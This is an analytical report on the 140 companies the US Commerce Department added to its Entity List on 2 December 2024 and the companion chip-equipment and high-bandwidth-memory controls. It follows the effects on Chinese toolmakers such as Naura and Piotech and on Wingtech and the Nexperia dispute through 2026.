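# The 140 additions to the US Entity List of 2 December 2024

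## What the rules of 2 December 2024 did

The Entity List is the US Department of Commerce's register of foreign companies, institutes and people that anyone needs a government licence to send goods covered by US export rules. On 2 December 2024 the department added 140 names, 136 in China and four in Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Most of the 140 make chipmaking machines or supply parts, materials and software for chip production. The rest include a few chip factories (fabs), several research institutes, and three companies that the US government accused of helping the Chinese government buy foreign chip firms.

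The additions were part of a campaign that began in October 2022, when the US restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial-intelligence chips and the tools needed to make them. The US tightened those limits a year later. China, meanwhile, invested in its own toolmakers, which the December 2024 package targeted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that the package was meant to slow China's development of AI with military uses and to impair the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry.

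BIS issued two rules that day. One changed the Entity List, and the other changed which goods the US controls and how far those controls extend to goods made in other countries. A listing's effect on a company depends on both rules.

### How a name gets onto the list

The interagency End-User Review Committee decides which companies to add to the Entity List. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has acted, is acting or poses a significant risk of acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), the rule that named the 140, the committee adds entries by majority vote but can remove or modify them only by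 unanimous vote.

That difference matters to suppliers whose customers could be listed. A company's supporters in government can keep it off the list only by denying the proposal a majority, but once it is listed, a single department can block its removal. The public has no formal say at any point, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS make these changes without notice or a comment period.

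Sellers can still trade with a listed company, but they must apply for a licence whenever it is a party to the deal, whether as buyer, middleman or end user, and most licence exceptions no longer apply. For the 140, the requirement covers every item under the US export regulations, including ordinary parts that an unlisted Chinese firm could buy without a licence. Each entry also sets a policy for judging applications. For 137 of the 140, that policy is a plain presumption of denial, which means officials will refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. BIS expected the whole rule to produce about 200 extra applications a year, little more than one per name. Few sellers will pay lawyers to prepare an application they expect to be refused.

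### Who the 140 are

BIS gave its reasons for the additions by group. The table follows BIS's wording closely, and the third column shows how many entries carry Footnote 5, which extends the restriction to certain chipmaking equipment produced outside the US.

| Stated ground | Entries | With Footnote 5 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiding the development or production of chips for military end use | 110 (106 in China, 4 abroad) | 0 | Naura, Piotech |
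| The same, plus involvement in advanced-node chips | 2 | 2 | Zhangjiang Laboratory |
| Acquiring, or trying to acquire, US tools that might end up at listed fabs | 2 | 2 | SMIC's Shanghai research arm |
| Significant risk of helping Huawei towards home-made advanced-node chips | 10 | 3 | SiCarrier, SwaySure |
| Significant risk of becoming involved in advanced-node chips | 1 | 1 | Wuhan Xinxin |
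| Helping Beijing acquire foreign chip firms and move them to China | 3 | 0 | Wingtech, JAC Capital, Wise Road Capital |
| Developing lithography technology jointly with fabs that make chips for the military | 7 | 0 | Dongfang Jingyuan |
| Supporting advanced-node chips and military modernisation | 1 | 1 | Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Microelectronics |
| Risk of diverting US goods to listed parties | 4 | 0 | Huafeng, a maker of test equipment |
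| **Total** | **140** | **9** | |

SMIC is China's leading contract chipmaker. Huawei, the telecoms company, designs AI chips that SMIC manufactures, and both were on the list already.

BIS made 110 of the 140 additions on the military end-use ground and published the same sentence for all of them. That sentence contains no facts about any individual company. The committee may have had such facts, since the legal test requires them, but an outsider cannot examine the case against Piotech, which makes machines that lay thin films on silicon wafers, separately from the case against a supplier of industrial gas. BIS gave a clearer reason for listing the ten firms in the Huawei group, though the accusation was weaker. It said they might contribute to Huawei's plans, but it did not allege that any had yet done so.

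The number 140 also overstates how many businesses were hit, because some have several entries. Five entries are Piotech and companies bearing its name in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenyang and Haining. Nine carry the name of Naura, a toolmaker with units in Beijing, Hefei, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Wuhan, Wuxi and Xi'an. Eleven are called Skyverse, one of them in Singapore, and another eleven have Zhichun in their names. Those four names account for 36 of the 140 entries. BIS had reason to list each one, because at the time the restrictions did not pass automatically to a listed company's subsidiaries. A rule of September 2025, now suspended, would extend the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed ones.

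Most of the 140 additions were Chinese equipment companies and their subsidiaries, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Few were fabs, and CXMT, China's strongest producer of DRAM (the working memory in computers), was not added.

Fourteen older entries also changed. Seven gained Footnote 5, bringing the total with that footnote to 16. The seven include SMIC, three of its manufacturing subsidiaries and the memory maker Fujian Jinhua. Applications to supply the three subsidiaries now face a blanket presumption of denial. The same applies to SMIC, except that BIS will review applications case by case for goods going to its plants that use 200-millimetre wafers, an older and smaller format. The other seven entries, all SMIC affiliates, got stricter terms for reviewing applications but no footnote.

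In the same rule, BIS removed three Chinese companies from its Validated End-User programme, which lets approved buyers receive certain US goods without a separate licence for each sale. One was AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, which had asked to leave the programme and is not among the 140.

The controls of 2022 and 2023 already barred most sales for advanced chip production in China, but they depended on what the exporter knew about the buyer's plans. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had got around them with shell companies and false assurances. Naming companies leaves less room for dispute about which sales the rules cover. It also helps governments such as the Dutch and the Japanese, which have fewer officials to investigate what a Chinese customer intends to do with a machine.

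### What the companion rule controls

The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), added controls on high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked so that they can feed data quickly to an AI processor. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the US dominate the market, and Huawei had been getting its supply from them. The new control applies to Korean as well as American HBM because the Korean firms make theirs with US tools.

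The regulation's control entry covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density "greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter", a level that every stack then in production exceeded. Density here is bandwidth divided by the area of the stack or package. *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a guide to the rules by the law firm Covington, also gives the threshold as 2, but CSIS says that country-wide controls begin above 3.3.

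The ceiling for a licence exception is 3.3. Below it, a company based in the US or a close partner country may send HBM to China without applying for a licence, provided that the firm designing the finished chip buys the memory directly, the memory goes straight to the packaging site, and the finished product stays under the limits for AI chips (with a narrow allowance for some US and allied packagers). A stack rated at 2.5 is controlled but may qualify for the exception. One rated at 3.5 needs a licence, which BIS refuses by default if the customer is Chinese. CSIS was about right that HBM2, a generation introduced in 2016, could still reach China on strict conditions but newer generations could not.

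BIS split equipment into two tiers. Tools that serve only advanced production need a licence for any buyer in China. Tools that are also useful to older fabs went into two new categories, 3B993 and 3B994, where the licence requirement depends mainly on the buyer and the intended use. Under the legal definition, a logic chip, the kind that does the computing, counts as advanced-node if it uses non-planar transistors or a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer. Flash memory counts at 128 layers or more.

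For DRAM, BIS replaced its old test (a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less) with thresholds for memory cell area (under 0.0019 square micrometres) and density (over 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre). Under the old test, manufacturers could pack in much more memory without shrinking the half-pitch, by using more compact cells or stacking them. The old test also did not cover HBM.

Several of the equipment and software controls target multipatterning, the method SMIC uses to make 7-nanometre chips. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns using extreme ultraviolet light, so it patterns the same layer several times on older machines. The new controls cover design software for multipatterning, programs that sharpen what an older machine can print, and instruments that check how well successive patterns line up.

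### Control over goods made abroad

US export law ordinarily covers American goods wherever they go, along with foreign goods that contain enough American content, in most cases 25 percent of the value. A foreign direct product rule extends this to goods made abroad with US technology, even if nothing in them came from America. BIS wrote two new rules of this kind. The equipment rule applies to the most advanced tools when they are bound for China, whoever the buyer is. The Footnote 5 rule applies to a much longer list of tools, but only where an entity with that footnote takes part in the deal, or where the goods will go into something such an entity makes, buys or orders.

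Under either rule, a foreign machine comes within US jurisdiction if it derives from specified US technology or software, if the plant that built it depends on equipment derived from such technology or software, or if it contains something from such a plant. A single chip can be enough. US tools are so common in chip factories that BIS told exporters to treat any chip inside a machine as a warning sign and to resolve the concern before shipping. CSIS said this logic could in principle cover every chipmaking tool in the world, including Chinese ones, though it doubted that Washington expected to enforce the rule against Chinese firms inside China. Enforcement is more likely against American and allied companies with something to lose.

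An annex to the rule lists 33 countries, including allies such as Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, whose exporters generally need no US licence under the new foreign direct product rules when they ship from home, unless they have a Chinese parent company. The equipment rule extends the same exemption to any other country that adopts equivalent controls. A Dutch company that moved production to Malaysia, for example, would lose much of the benefit, so it has a reason to keep production in the Netherlands. The annex omits South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel, which are all important to the equipment trade. Officials told CSIS that the exemption was meant to induce Seoul to align its controls with those of Washington, Tokyo and The Hague. CSIS thought Seoul might prefer to stay outside and let Beijing blame Washington.

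The Entity List additions took effect immediately, but exporters had until 31 December 2024 to comply with the Footnote 5 restrictions, the HBM limits and the equipment controls. CSIS regarded delay as one of the package's main weaknesses, though most of the delay came before the rules were issued. Press reports in July 2024 had said that HBM controls were likely, and Chinese buyers were stockpiling by early August. BIS later amended and clarified parts of the companion rule, so the details here are as of December 2024.

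### Three sales

An American supplier that wants to sell a valve to Piotech needs a licence, because the valve is a US product and Piotech is on the list. BIS will review the application with a presumption of denial. The same rule applies however simple the valve is, and even if a distributor in a third country delivers it.

Suppose a Korean toolmaker ships an etching machine from Korea to SwaySure, one of the fabs in the Huawei group. The machine belongs to category 3B993 and contains a chip made with US equipment. SwaySure has Footnote 5, so the machine falls under US jurisdiction even though a Korean firm built it in Korea. South Korea is not among the 33 exempt countries, so the seller needs a US licence unless Seoul applies equivalent controls of its own. SwaySure's entry sets a presumption of denial for machines in this category. According to Covington's guide, for close partner countries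 outside the 33, the Footnote 5 rule requires a licence only for 3B993 items, so simpler machines can be shipped from those countries without one.

The third sale is a Korean component for Naura, made without American technology and with too little American content to put it under US jurisdiction. Naura is on the list without Footnote 5, so its entry requires a licence only for goods already under US jurisdiction, and the Korean firm does not need one for this component. It could still need one in two cases. If the part is specially designed for one of the most advanced tools and contains a chip made with US equipment, the equipment rule may apply, since it covers every buyer in China. If the part is of a controlled type and the firm knows it will go into a machine SMIC has ordered, SMIC's own Footnote 5 can bring the sale under the rules.

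Allied controls did not stop companies from selling components to Chinese toolmakers, and CSIS counted the new listings as a remedy for that gap. The Naura sale suggests the remedy was partial. BIS applied Footnote 5 to fabs and research bodies but to none of the commercial toolmakers. If a component has no American link, the government of the country that makes it mostly decides whether Naura can buy it.

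## The toolmakers: Naura, Piotech and SiCarrier

Naura is China's largest toolmaker and the best-known name among the 140. The state-backed company, founded in 2001, sells machines for most steps of chip production other than lithography. Most of its revenue comes from deposition machines, which lay thin films on a silicon wafer, and etchers, which cut patterns into those films. The two brought in more than 11.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, according to *北方华创：收入持续增长* (胡, 2025), a Chinese broker's note.

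Naura was growing fast before the listing. Its revenue rose 50 percent in 2023 and 35 percent in 2024, to 29.8 billion yuan, according to 周 and 李 (2026) in *平台化半导体设备龙头*. But *Slaying Self-Reliance*, a December 2024 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, placed Naura's machines well behind the best foreign ones. Chinese toolmakers as a whole had only 14 percent of their home market in 2023.

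Piotech specialises in deposition, and its sales in the first nine months of 2024 were about a ninth of Naura's. SiCarrier was younger and more obscure. TechNode's *Semicon China 2025* (2025) reported that it started in Shenzhen in 2021 and that its main backer is a city government fund that has also invested in SwaySure and another chip factory with Huawei ties. Industry insiders told Verdict that SiCarrier grew out of a Huawei unit.

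The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Naura and Piotech for aiding the production of chips for military end use, and SiCarrier because it might help Huawei get advanced-node chips made in China. License applications for exports to all three face the usual presumption of denial. None has a Footnote 5 designation, which BIS reserved for entities that develop or produce advanced-node chips, or might do so. Toolmakers sell machines to such firms but don't make chips.

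ACM Research is an American company with shares on a US exchange, but it does most of its business through a Shanghai subsidiary that makes machines for cleaning and plating wafers. BIS added that subsidiary and a Korean one to the Entity List on military grounds, so the parent needs a US licence to send American parts to its own Shanghai factory.

### What the listing could cut off

Toolmakers buy many of the modules in their machines, such as vacuum pumps, radio-frequency generators and gas-delivery units. The US and Japan are the largest suppliers, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025). In this testimony to a House subcommittee, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology controls at the White House and the State Department, argued for much tighter rules.

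The listing lets US officials block American modules, software and spare parts, as well as the technical data that a supplier's engineers share during installation or repairs. A toolmaker that loses its pump supplier has to find another or redesign the machine around a different pump. Its customers may then want to retest the machine before paying for it.

Since October 2022, US firms had already needed licences to help Chinese companies build more advanced chipmaking tools. CSIS thought the earlier end-use controls should in theory have covered most of the US government's concerns about the newly listed firms.

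Chinese toolmakers had also had two years to prepare, and Rhodium said they had been stockpiling parts and reducing their dependence on US suppliers for years. Naura's operating cash flow fell 60 percent in the first nine months of 2024. Quartr's *NAURA Technology Group (002371) Q3 2024 earnings summary* attributes the fall to bigger payments for supplies to meet orders. Naura may have bought the supplies only for that purpose, but the purchases would still have left it with more in stock when the listing came.

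Local parts helped too. TrendForce's *A Quick Recap* (2024) reports that the chairman of AMEC, a big toolmaker that BIS left off the list, put the domestic share of parts in its etchers at 60 percent. Such percentages can mislead, because a toolmaker cannot ship an etcher if even one imported part is missing.

CSIS nevertheless saw reasons to name these companies. It said that a list of names gives clarity, and it pointed to the gap in allied controls on components, which it thought greatly raised the chance that China would build its own equipment industry. A listing without Footnote 5 leaves many foreign-made parts outside US jurisdiction, so its effect depended largely on whether foreign suppliers would become wary of selling to these companies.

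Rhodium thought some might, since Washington often tightens entries after making them. Almost a year later, McGuire testified that allied firms were still selling components to Chinese toolmakers. Allied governments restricted components only if they were specially designed for tools whose export to all of China was controlled by those governments. Toolmakers often design their machines to take modules from competing vendors, so a Japanese part can frequently replace an American one. McGuire thought this had greatly weakened the US controls.

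### Share prices and first reactions

Investors took the news calmly. Naura's shares fell 3 percent and Piotech's 5.3 percent on 3 December 2024, according to the Associated Press report *U.S. adds 140 firms to list of Chinese technology companies* (Kurtenbach, 2024). Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, gained 4.6 percent, but the Nikkei index rose 2.3 percent that day, so about half of the gain came from the general market rise. In the US, Applied Materials rose 4.9 percent.

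A one-day move in a share price mostly reflects how much the news surprised investors. Press reports had prepared traders for new controls, and Rhodium says markets welcomed accounts that portrayed the rules as light. The big foreign toolmakers made roughly 40 percent of their revenue in China, by McGuire's figures, and their shareholders had probably feared worse. The small falls in Naura's and Piotech's shares could mean that investors expected little harm, or equally that prices already reflected the harm they expected.

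Piotech's chairman, Lü Guangquan, said that the company's products covered every technology node in use on Chinese production lines, TrendForce reported. McGuire estimates that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, a technology from 2004. The two claims are compatible because a fab can use Piotech's machines to deposit films and still depend on Dutch ones for lithography.

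### Sales since the listing

Both companies kept growing. The table compares the first nine months of three years, in billions of yuan. The 2024 figures cover a period that ended two months before the listing, and are calculated from the growth rates reported a year later.

| | Jan–Sept 2024 | Jan–Sept 2025 | Jan–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naura, revenue | 20.5 | 27.3 (+33%) | 31.5 (+15%) |
| Naura, net profit | 4.5 | 5.1 (+15%) | 5.4 (+5%) |
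| Piotech, revenue | 2.3 | 4.2 (+85%) | 5.2 (+24%) |
| Piotech, net profit | 0.27 | 0.56 (+105%) | 2.43 (+337%) |

The Naura figures come from 胡's note and 张's *半导体设备企业三季报* (2026), a review of the sector's third-quarter results for the business outlet Yicai. The Piotech figures come from two Chinese financial newspapers, 中国证券报 (2025) and 每日经济新闻 (*拓荆科技：Q3净利润同比增长135% 环比增长40%*, 2026).

Naura's sales held up better than its profits. In 2025, revenue rose 31 percent to 39.4 billion yuan while net profit fell 1.8 percent, according to 吕 and 王 (2026), analysts at the broker Huatai. Profit had grown 44 percent in 2024. In the first half of 2026, revenue rose 24.9 percent and profit rose 5.05 percent, according to the company's filing (北方华创, *2026年半年度报告摘要*, 2026).

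According to *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth* (Li, 2026), heavier research spending, higher sales costs and weaker margins held back profit. Naura said its gross margin for the first nine months of 2026 had fallen from 41.4 to 39.4 percent because customers were still testing several new products, component changes had raised costs, and it had given large buyers discounts to gain market share. The discounts have nothing to do with the listing. Some of the added component costs could come from replacing American parts, although Naura did not say so.

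Naura also widened its range in 2025. According to the broker's note *25Q3 收入利润同比稳健增长，平台型优势不断增强* (2025), Naura launched its first ion implanters, which drive atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity, and a machine that fills vertical channels through a chip with copper. High-bandwidth memory uses such channels to connect its stacked chips. CSIS had listed ion implantation and equipment for making the channels among the areas where BIS tightened controls in December 2024, so Naura was entering markets that Washington was trying to close to foreign competitors.

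Naura also grew partly through acquisition. According to the same note, it took control of Kingsemi, which makes machines for coating wafers with light-sensitive chemicals. BIS had listed Kingsemi too. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) put Naura fifth among the world's toolmakers by sales in 2025, up from eighth in 2022.

Piotech's net profit rose by about 1.87 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, but most of the increase came from financial assets rather than its machines. Gains on those assets were 1.62 billion yuan higher than a year earlier. Its main business also improved, with gross profit up by about 770 million yuan.

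Investments had the opposite effect at ACM's Shanghai subsidiary. Its net profit fell 86 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to 82 million yuan, which the company blamed on much smaller investment gains. Its order book stood at 17.1 billion yuan in late September, up 88 percent from a year earlier. Orders are better evidence of demand than either company's profit, but they do not prove that a toolmaker can get the parts to fill them.

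SiCarrier was still a private company in 2025, so the evidence on it is different. In March, less than four months after the listing, it showed about 30 products at the Semicon China trade fair in Shanghai, including several kinds of deposition machine and an etcher. *China’s new chip tool champion SiCarrier offers self-reliance hope amid US restrictions* (Chen, 2025) reports that the company advertised them as "100 per cent domestically controllable". Verdict's sources said most of the equipment was still in development and not ready for mass production.

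Li reported in *Huawei-tied SiCarrier guns for US$2.8 billion funding* that SiCarrier was also trying to raise US$2.8 billion for about a quarter of a subsidiary that excluded its lithography business. The listing clearly had not made the company avoid publicity. But machines ready to exhibit in March must have been in development long before December, so the fair is weak evidence of how SiCarrier coped without American suppliers.

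The US worry about Huawei looks better founded now than the listing's cautious wording suggested. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Huawei was becoming a central organiser of China's equipment supply chain, backing lithography suppliers and connecting them with SMIC.

### How much the sales figures can show

The US measures both hurt and helped Naura's sales, so the table doesn't prove that the listing failed. The listing made Naura's machines harder to build, but the companion rule and the earlier controls kept Chinese fabs from buying some competing foreign machines.

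Analysts at the industry association SEMI, whom 张 cites, said Chinese fabs were deliberately buying more local equipment. SEMI's figures show China's equipment spending levelling off at $49.3 billion in 2025 after two years of rapid expansion, so Naura's growth that year probably owed much to customers switching from foreign suppliers. Shortages abroad also encouraged switching. By August 2026, customers of leading foreign toolmakers faced waits of up to 24 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Chip Toolmakers Post 400% Profit Surge* (2026).

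The accounts also lag behind orders. Piotech has said that it usually delivers a machine three to six months after an order, and customers then take roughly three to 24 months to test and accept it. A machine ordered on the day of the listing could therefore enter the accounts at any time from mid-2025 to mid-2027. Much of the 2025 revenue must have come from machines that the toolmakers had built, or at least bought parts for, before BIS acted.

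That makes 2026 the better test, and the latest quarter was weak. In July to September, Naura's revenue grew only 1.3 percent from a year earlier and Piotech's 1.8 percent. The year-earlier quarter had been exceptional for both companies, with Piotech's revenue more than doubling. The broker Everbright also cited a change in the mix of Piotech machines that customers had accepted. Revenue at E-Town, another listed toolmaker, grew 10 percent, and the company announced a new factory costing 1.8 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s E-Town Reports Solid Third-Quarter Earnings, Unveils USD270 Million Gear Capacity Expansion* (2026).

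AMEC is the closest thing to a control group, because it makes etchers and deposition machines for the same Chinese market and was not among the 140. Its gross margin rose 2.6 percentage points in the first half of 2026 while Naura's fell, but Piotech's rose by more than eight points even though Piotech is on the list. AMEC also had orders worth more than 18 billion yuan and deliveries booked into the first half of 2027. With so few companies and such different products, a modest effect of the listing would be hard to see.

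The most direct sign of trouble with parts came in October 2026, when Naura warned that tight supplies of certain materials were putting some deliveries under pressure. Li (2026) reported in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* that component shortages could delay revenue across the sector.

Naura did not say which materials were short or why. The worldwide AI boom would be enough to explain a shortage, but the Entity List could have made it worse for Naura. A toolmaker that cannot buy American parts loses little while parts are plentiful, because it can order from Japan, but having fewer suppliers hurts more when all of them have backlogs. If that is what happened to Naura, the listing only began to hurt the company nearly two years later.

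Rhodium forecast in December 2024 that losing US suppliers was unlikely to constrain the toolmakers' development much. Their sales, orders and new products were consistent with that forecast at least until the autumn of 2026, though strong demand for local tools could have hidden real harm from losing those suppliers. Rhodium was also concerned that foreign suppliers would shy away from listed customers, but the trade in components had not stopped when McGuire testified in November 2025.

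McGuire wanted Commerce to apply the Footnote 5 designation to every Chinese toolmaker. That alone would do little to restrict a Japanese pump shipped from Japan, because Japan is one of the 33 countries whose exporters are exempt. So he also asked Commerce to suspend the exemption for each country until its controls matched those of the US.

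## Wingtech, the two investment firms and China's countermeasures

BIS listed Wingtech Technology and two investment firms, JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital, for allegedly helping the Chinese government acquire foreign firms with "sensitive semiconductor manufacturing capability" and move them to China. BIS called that capability critical to the defence industries of the US and its allies. It named no deals, but the obvious one is the purchase of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker that the two investment firms bought and Wingtech now owns.

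Nexperia was once part of Philips and then of NXP, a Dutch chip company. In 2016 NXP agreed to sell it for $2.75 billion to a consortium led by JAC Capital and Wise Road. Wingtech, which assembled phones for other brands, then bought out the investors. It paid more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) between 2018 and 2020 for full ownership, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wise Road also tried to buy Magnachip, a South Korean chipmaker listed in New York, but the two companies dropped the deal in 2021 after US officials objected on security grounds.

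These deals support the claim that the firms were buying foreign chip businesses. They are weaker evidence that Beijing directed the purchases or that anyone planned to move the factories, and BIS published no facts on either point.

Nexperia makes mainly simple parts, such as diodes and transistors, and no advanced chips. It ships more than 110 billion items a year, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). Carmakers cannot finish a car without such parts. The US was apparently worried here about who controls the supply of basic components, whereas most of the other listings concerned China's ability to make its own chips.

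The listing had little direct effect on JAC Capital and Wise Road, because investment firms need few of the goods, software and technology that it restricts. It does not freeze their assets or forbid them to invest. It probably did more harm to their reputation, since a foreign company considering selling to them now had reason to expect trouble with US regulators.

### What the listing did to Wingtech

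Wingtech had more to lose. It was the world's third-largest designer and builder of smartphones for other brands, with 20.6 percent of that market in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-sanctioned Apple supplier Wingtech shifts focus to chips, citing geopolitics*. US rules allow customers to buy from a listed company, but an assembler also needs chips, software and design data, much of it American, and the licence requirement covers those.

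BIS had listed only the parent company, not the subsidiaries that ran the assembly plants, but at least one big customer left anyway. Before the listing, Wingtech had won an order for 2.27 million notebook computers worth 14.5 billion yuan. The customer began holding back new orders in December 2024 and cancelled the notebook order in January 2025, according to a company filing quoted by the technology newspaper DIGITIMES. Wingtech said the customer had adopted a stricter reading of the Entity List rules. The filing did not name the customer, but DIGITIMES reported the cancellation as a blow to Wingtech's business with Apple.

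Less than a month after the listing, Wingtech announced that it would sell the assembly business and concentrate on chips, ThePrint reported. The buyer was Luxshare, another Apple supplier. The assets were worth about 4.6 billion yuan, according to TrendForce, and Wingtech said the listing had damaged the business broadly. Gasgoo's *Luxshare Precision terminates acquisition of Wingtech's India assets* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Wingtech had, by its own account, transferred everything except some land in India, but Luxshare had cancelled the Indian part of the deal and gone to arbitration.

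Wingtech's revenue fell 25 percent to 25.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, but its net profit more than tripled to 474 million yuan. Quartr's *Wingtech Technology (600745) Q2 2025 earnings summary* (2025) attributes the improvement to lower costs and smaller losses in assembly. If those losses were smaller than a year earlier, the assembly business was already losing money before BIS acted, and the listing may have hastened a sale that made commercial sense anyway.

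Nexperia, meanwhile, was doing well. Wingtech's chip revenue grew 12.2 percent to 4.3 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, according to Quartr's *Wingtech Technology (600745) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025). BIS had listed Wingtech for buying foreign chip firms, but for almost ten months the listing hurt Wingtech's phone and laptop business without hurting Nexperia.

### How the Affiliates Rule reached Nexperia

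On 29 September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. Nexperia was not on the list, but Wingtech owned all of it. After a 60-day grace period, suppliers would have needed the same licences for Nexperia as for Wingtech.

The restrictions also apply down chains of ownership. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's guide, *US significantly expands export control restricted party lists to reach affiliates*, compares the test to a light switch, because each company in the chain is either restricted or not. If a listed company owns 60 percent of a second company, which owns 50 percent of a third, the rule covers the third even though the listed company has only a 30 percent economic interest in it. This is because the second company counts as restricted and owns half of the third. Wingtech holds Nexperia through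 a subsidiary, Yuching Holding, so this matters for Nexperia and every company it owns.

The rule covered thousands of Chinese firms, according to Caixin Global's *US formally suspends sweeping export control rule for one year* (2025). It also extended the listings of JAC Capital and Wise Road to any company in which they held a majority.

In late 2023, Nexperia's managers asked the Dutch economy ministry to help the company gain recognition as Dutch, after Britain had blocked its purchase of a chip factory in Wales. But Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and the founder of Wingtech, resisted changes that would have protected Nexperia from the US restrictions, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*.

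### The Dutch intervention and China's export block

Three governments and a Dutch court then acted within eight days, and the governments spent November undoing part of what they had done.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule |
| 30 September | The Dutch economy minister takes power to block major decisions at Nexperia |
| 1 October | Nexperia executives ask the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam, to investigate |
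| 4 October | China bars Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain products |
| 7 October | After a hearing, the court suspends Zhang and puts nearly all Nexperia's shares under an administrator |
| 10 November | The US suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year |
| 19 November | The Dutch minister suspends his order |

The minister used the Goods Availability Act, which no Dutch government had invoked since 1952. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) gives the reason as Zhang's improper transfer of assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. Wingtech denies the allegations against him.

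The Dutch government has also denied acting under US pressure, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported. Minutes quoted in a court ruling show, however, that State Department officials told Dutch officials on 12 June 2025 that having the same Chinese owner as chief executive was "problematic", according to DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). A fuller quotation published by KION, a Californian news station, links his replacement to an exemption from the Entity List. The Dutch government has since said it was working to secure such an exemption.

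The minutes do not show that the Americans asked for the minister's order or the court case. The managers had approached the ministry in 2023, which suggests that the Dutch had their own reasons. The court said that the minister's order played no part in its February 2026 ruling, although the Dutch state had joined the case to explain the order, according to a ministerial letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. The US rule may well explain why the minister acted on 30 September, but it is a weaker explanation for why he wanted to act at all.

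In that February ruling, the court ordered a full investigation and kept its emergency measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* says that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care. There were also signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". He had stopped honouring agreements with the ministry and had reduced European managers' powers. The court had not yet decided whether this amounted to mismanagement. If its reading is right, the prospect of US restrictions helped cause the kind of conduct that BIS had cited as grounds for listing Wingtech.

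China's export block did more immediate damage than the US rule, which was still in its grace period. About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers warned of serious production problems. The block came five days after the US rule and four days after the Dutch order, so the timing fits retaliation against either, though Courthouse News describes it as Beijing's response to the Dutch seizure. China eased the block in November, reportedly as part of a trade deal between Presidents Xi and Trump.

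### Nexperia at the end of 2026

Nexperia remained split after the Affiliates Rule was suspended. The Dutch company says it lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries, and it removed them from its accounts from 1 October 2025. That contributed to one-off losses of $1.18 billion for the year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Revenue held steady at $2.04 billion.

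The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, while the Chinese side has found other sources for its silicon wafers. Nexperia is also suing Wingtech for $2 billion, alleging that Wingtech built a separate supply chain in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

BIS had accused Wingtech of trying to move foreign chip capability to China. The court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia say Wingtech now controls Nexperia's Chinese plants, but those plants were already in China. Wingtech has lost control of Nexperia's European operations, at least for now.

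One of the officials' main arguments against returning control to Wingtech is that it could threaten Nexperia's ability to operate, given the export controls that several major countries are introducing (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). On 11 November 2026 the court allowed the officials to look for investors and ordered Wingtech not to interfere, with fines of up to €300 million if it does. Wingtech is appealing.

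Wingtech says the officials' preferred plan would leave it with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest of Nexperia. The officials say they have not decided to reduce its ownership. A minority stake would take the rest of Nexperia below the Affiliates Rule's 50 percent threshold. The present arrangement does not, because Yuching Holding still owns the shares and the administrator holds them only temporarily. If the rule came back into force, Nexperia would probably need an exemption or a new majority owner. Its interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, has said the company could still reunite with its Chinese operations, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

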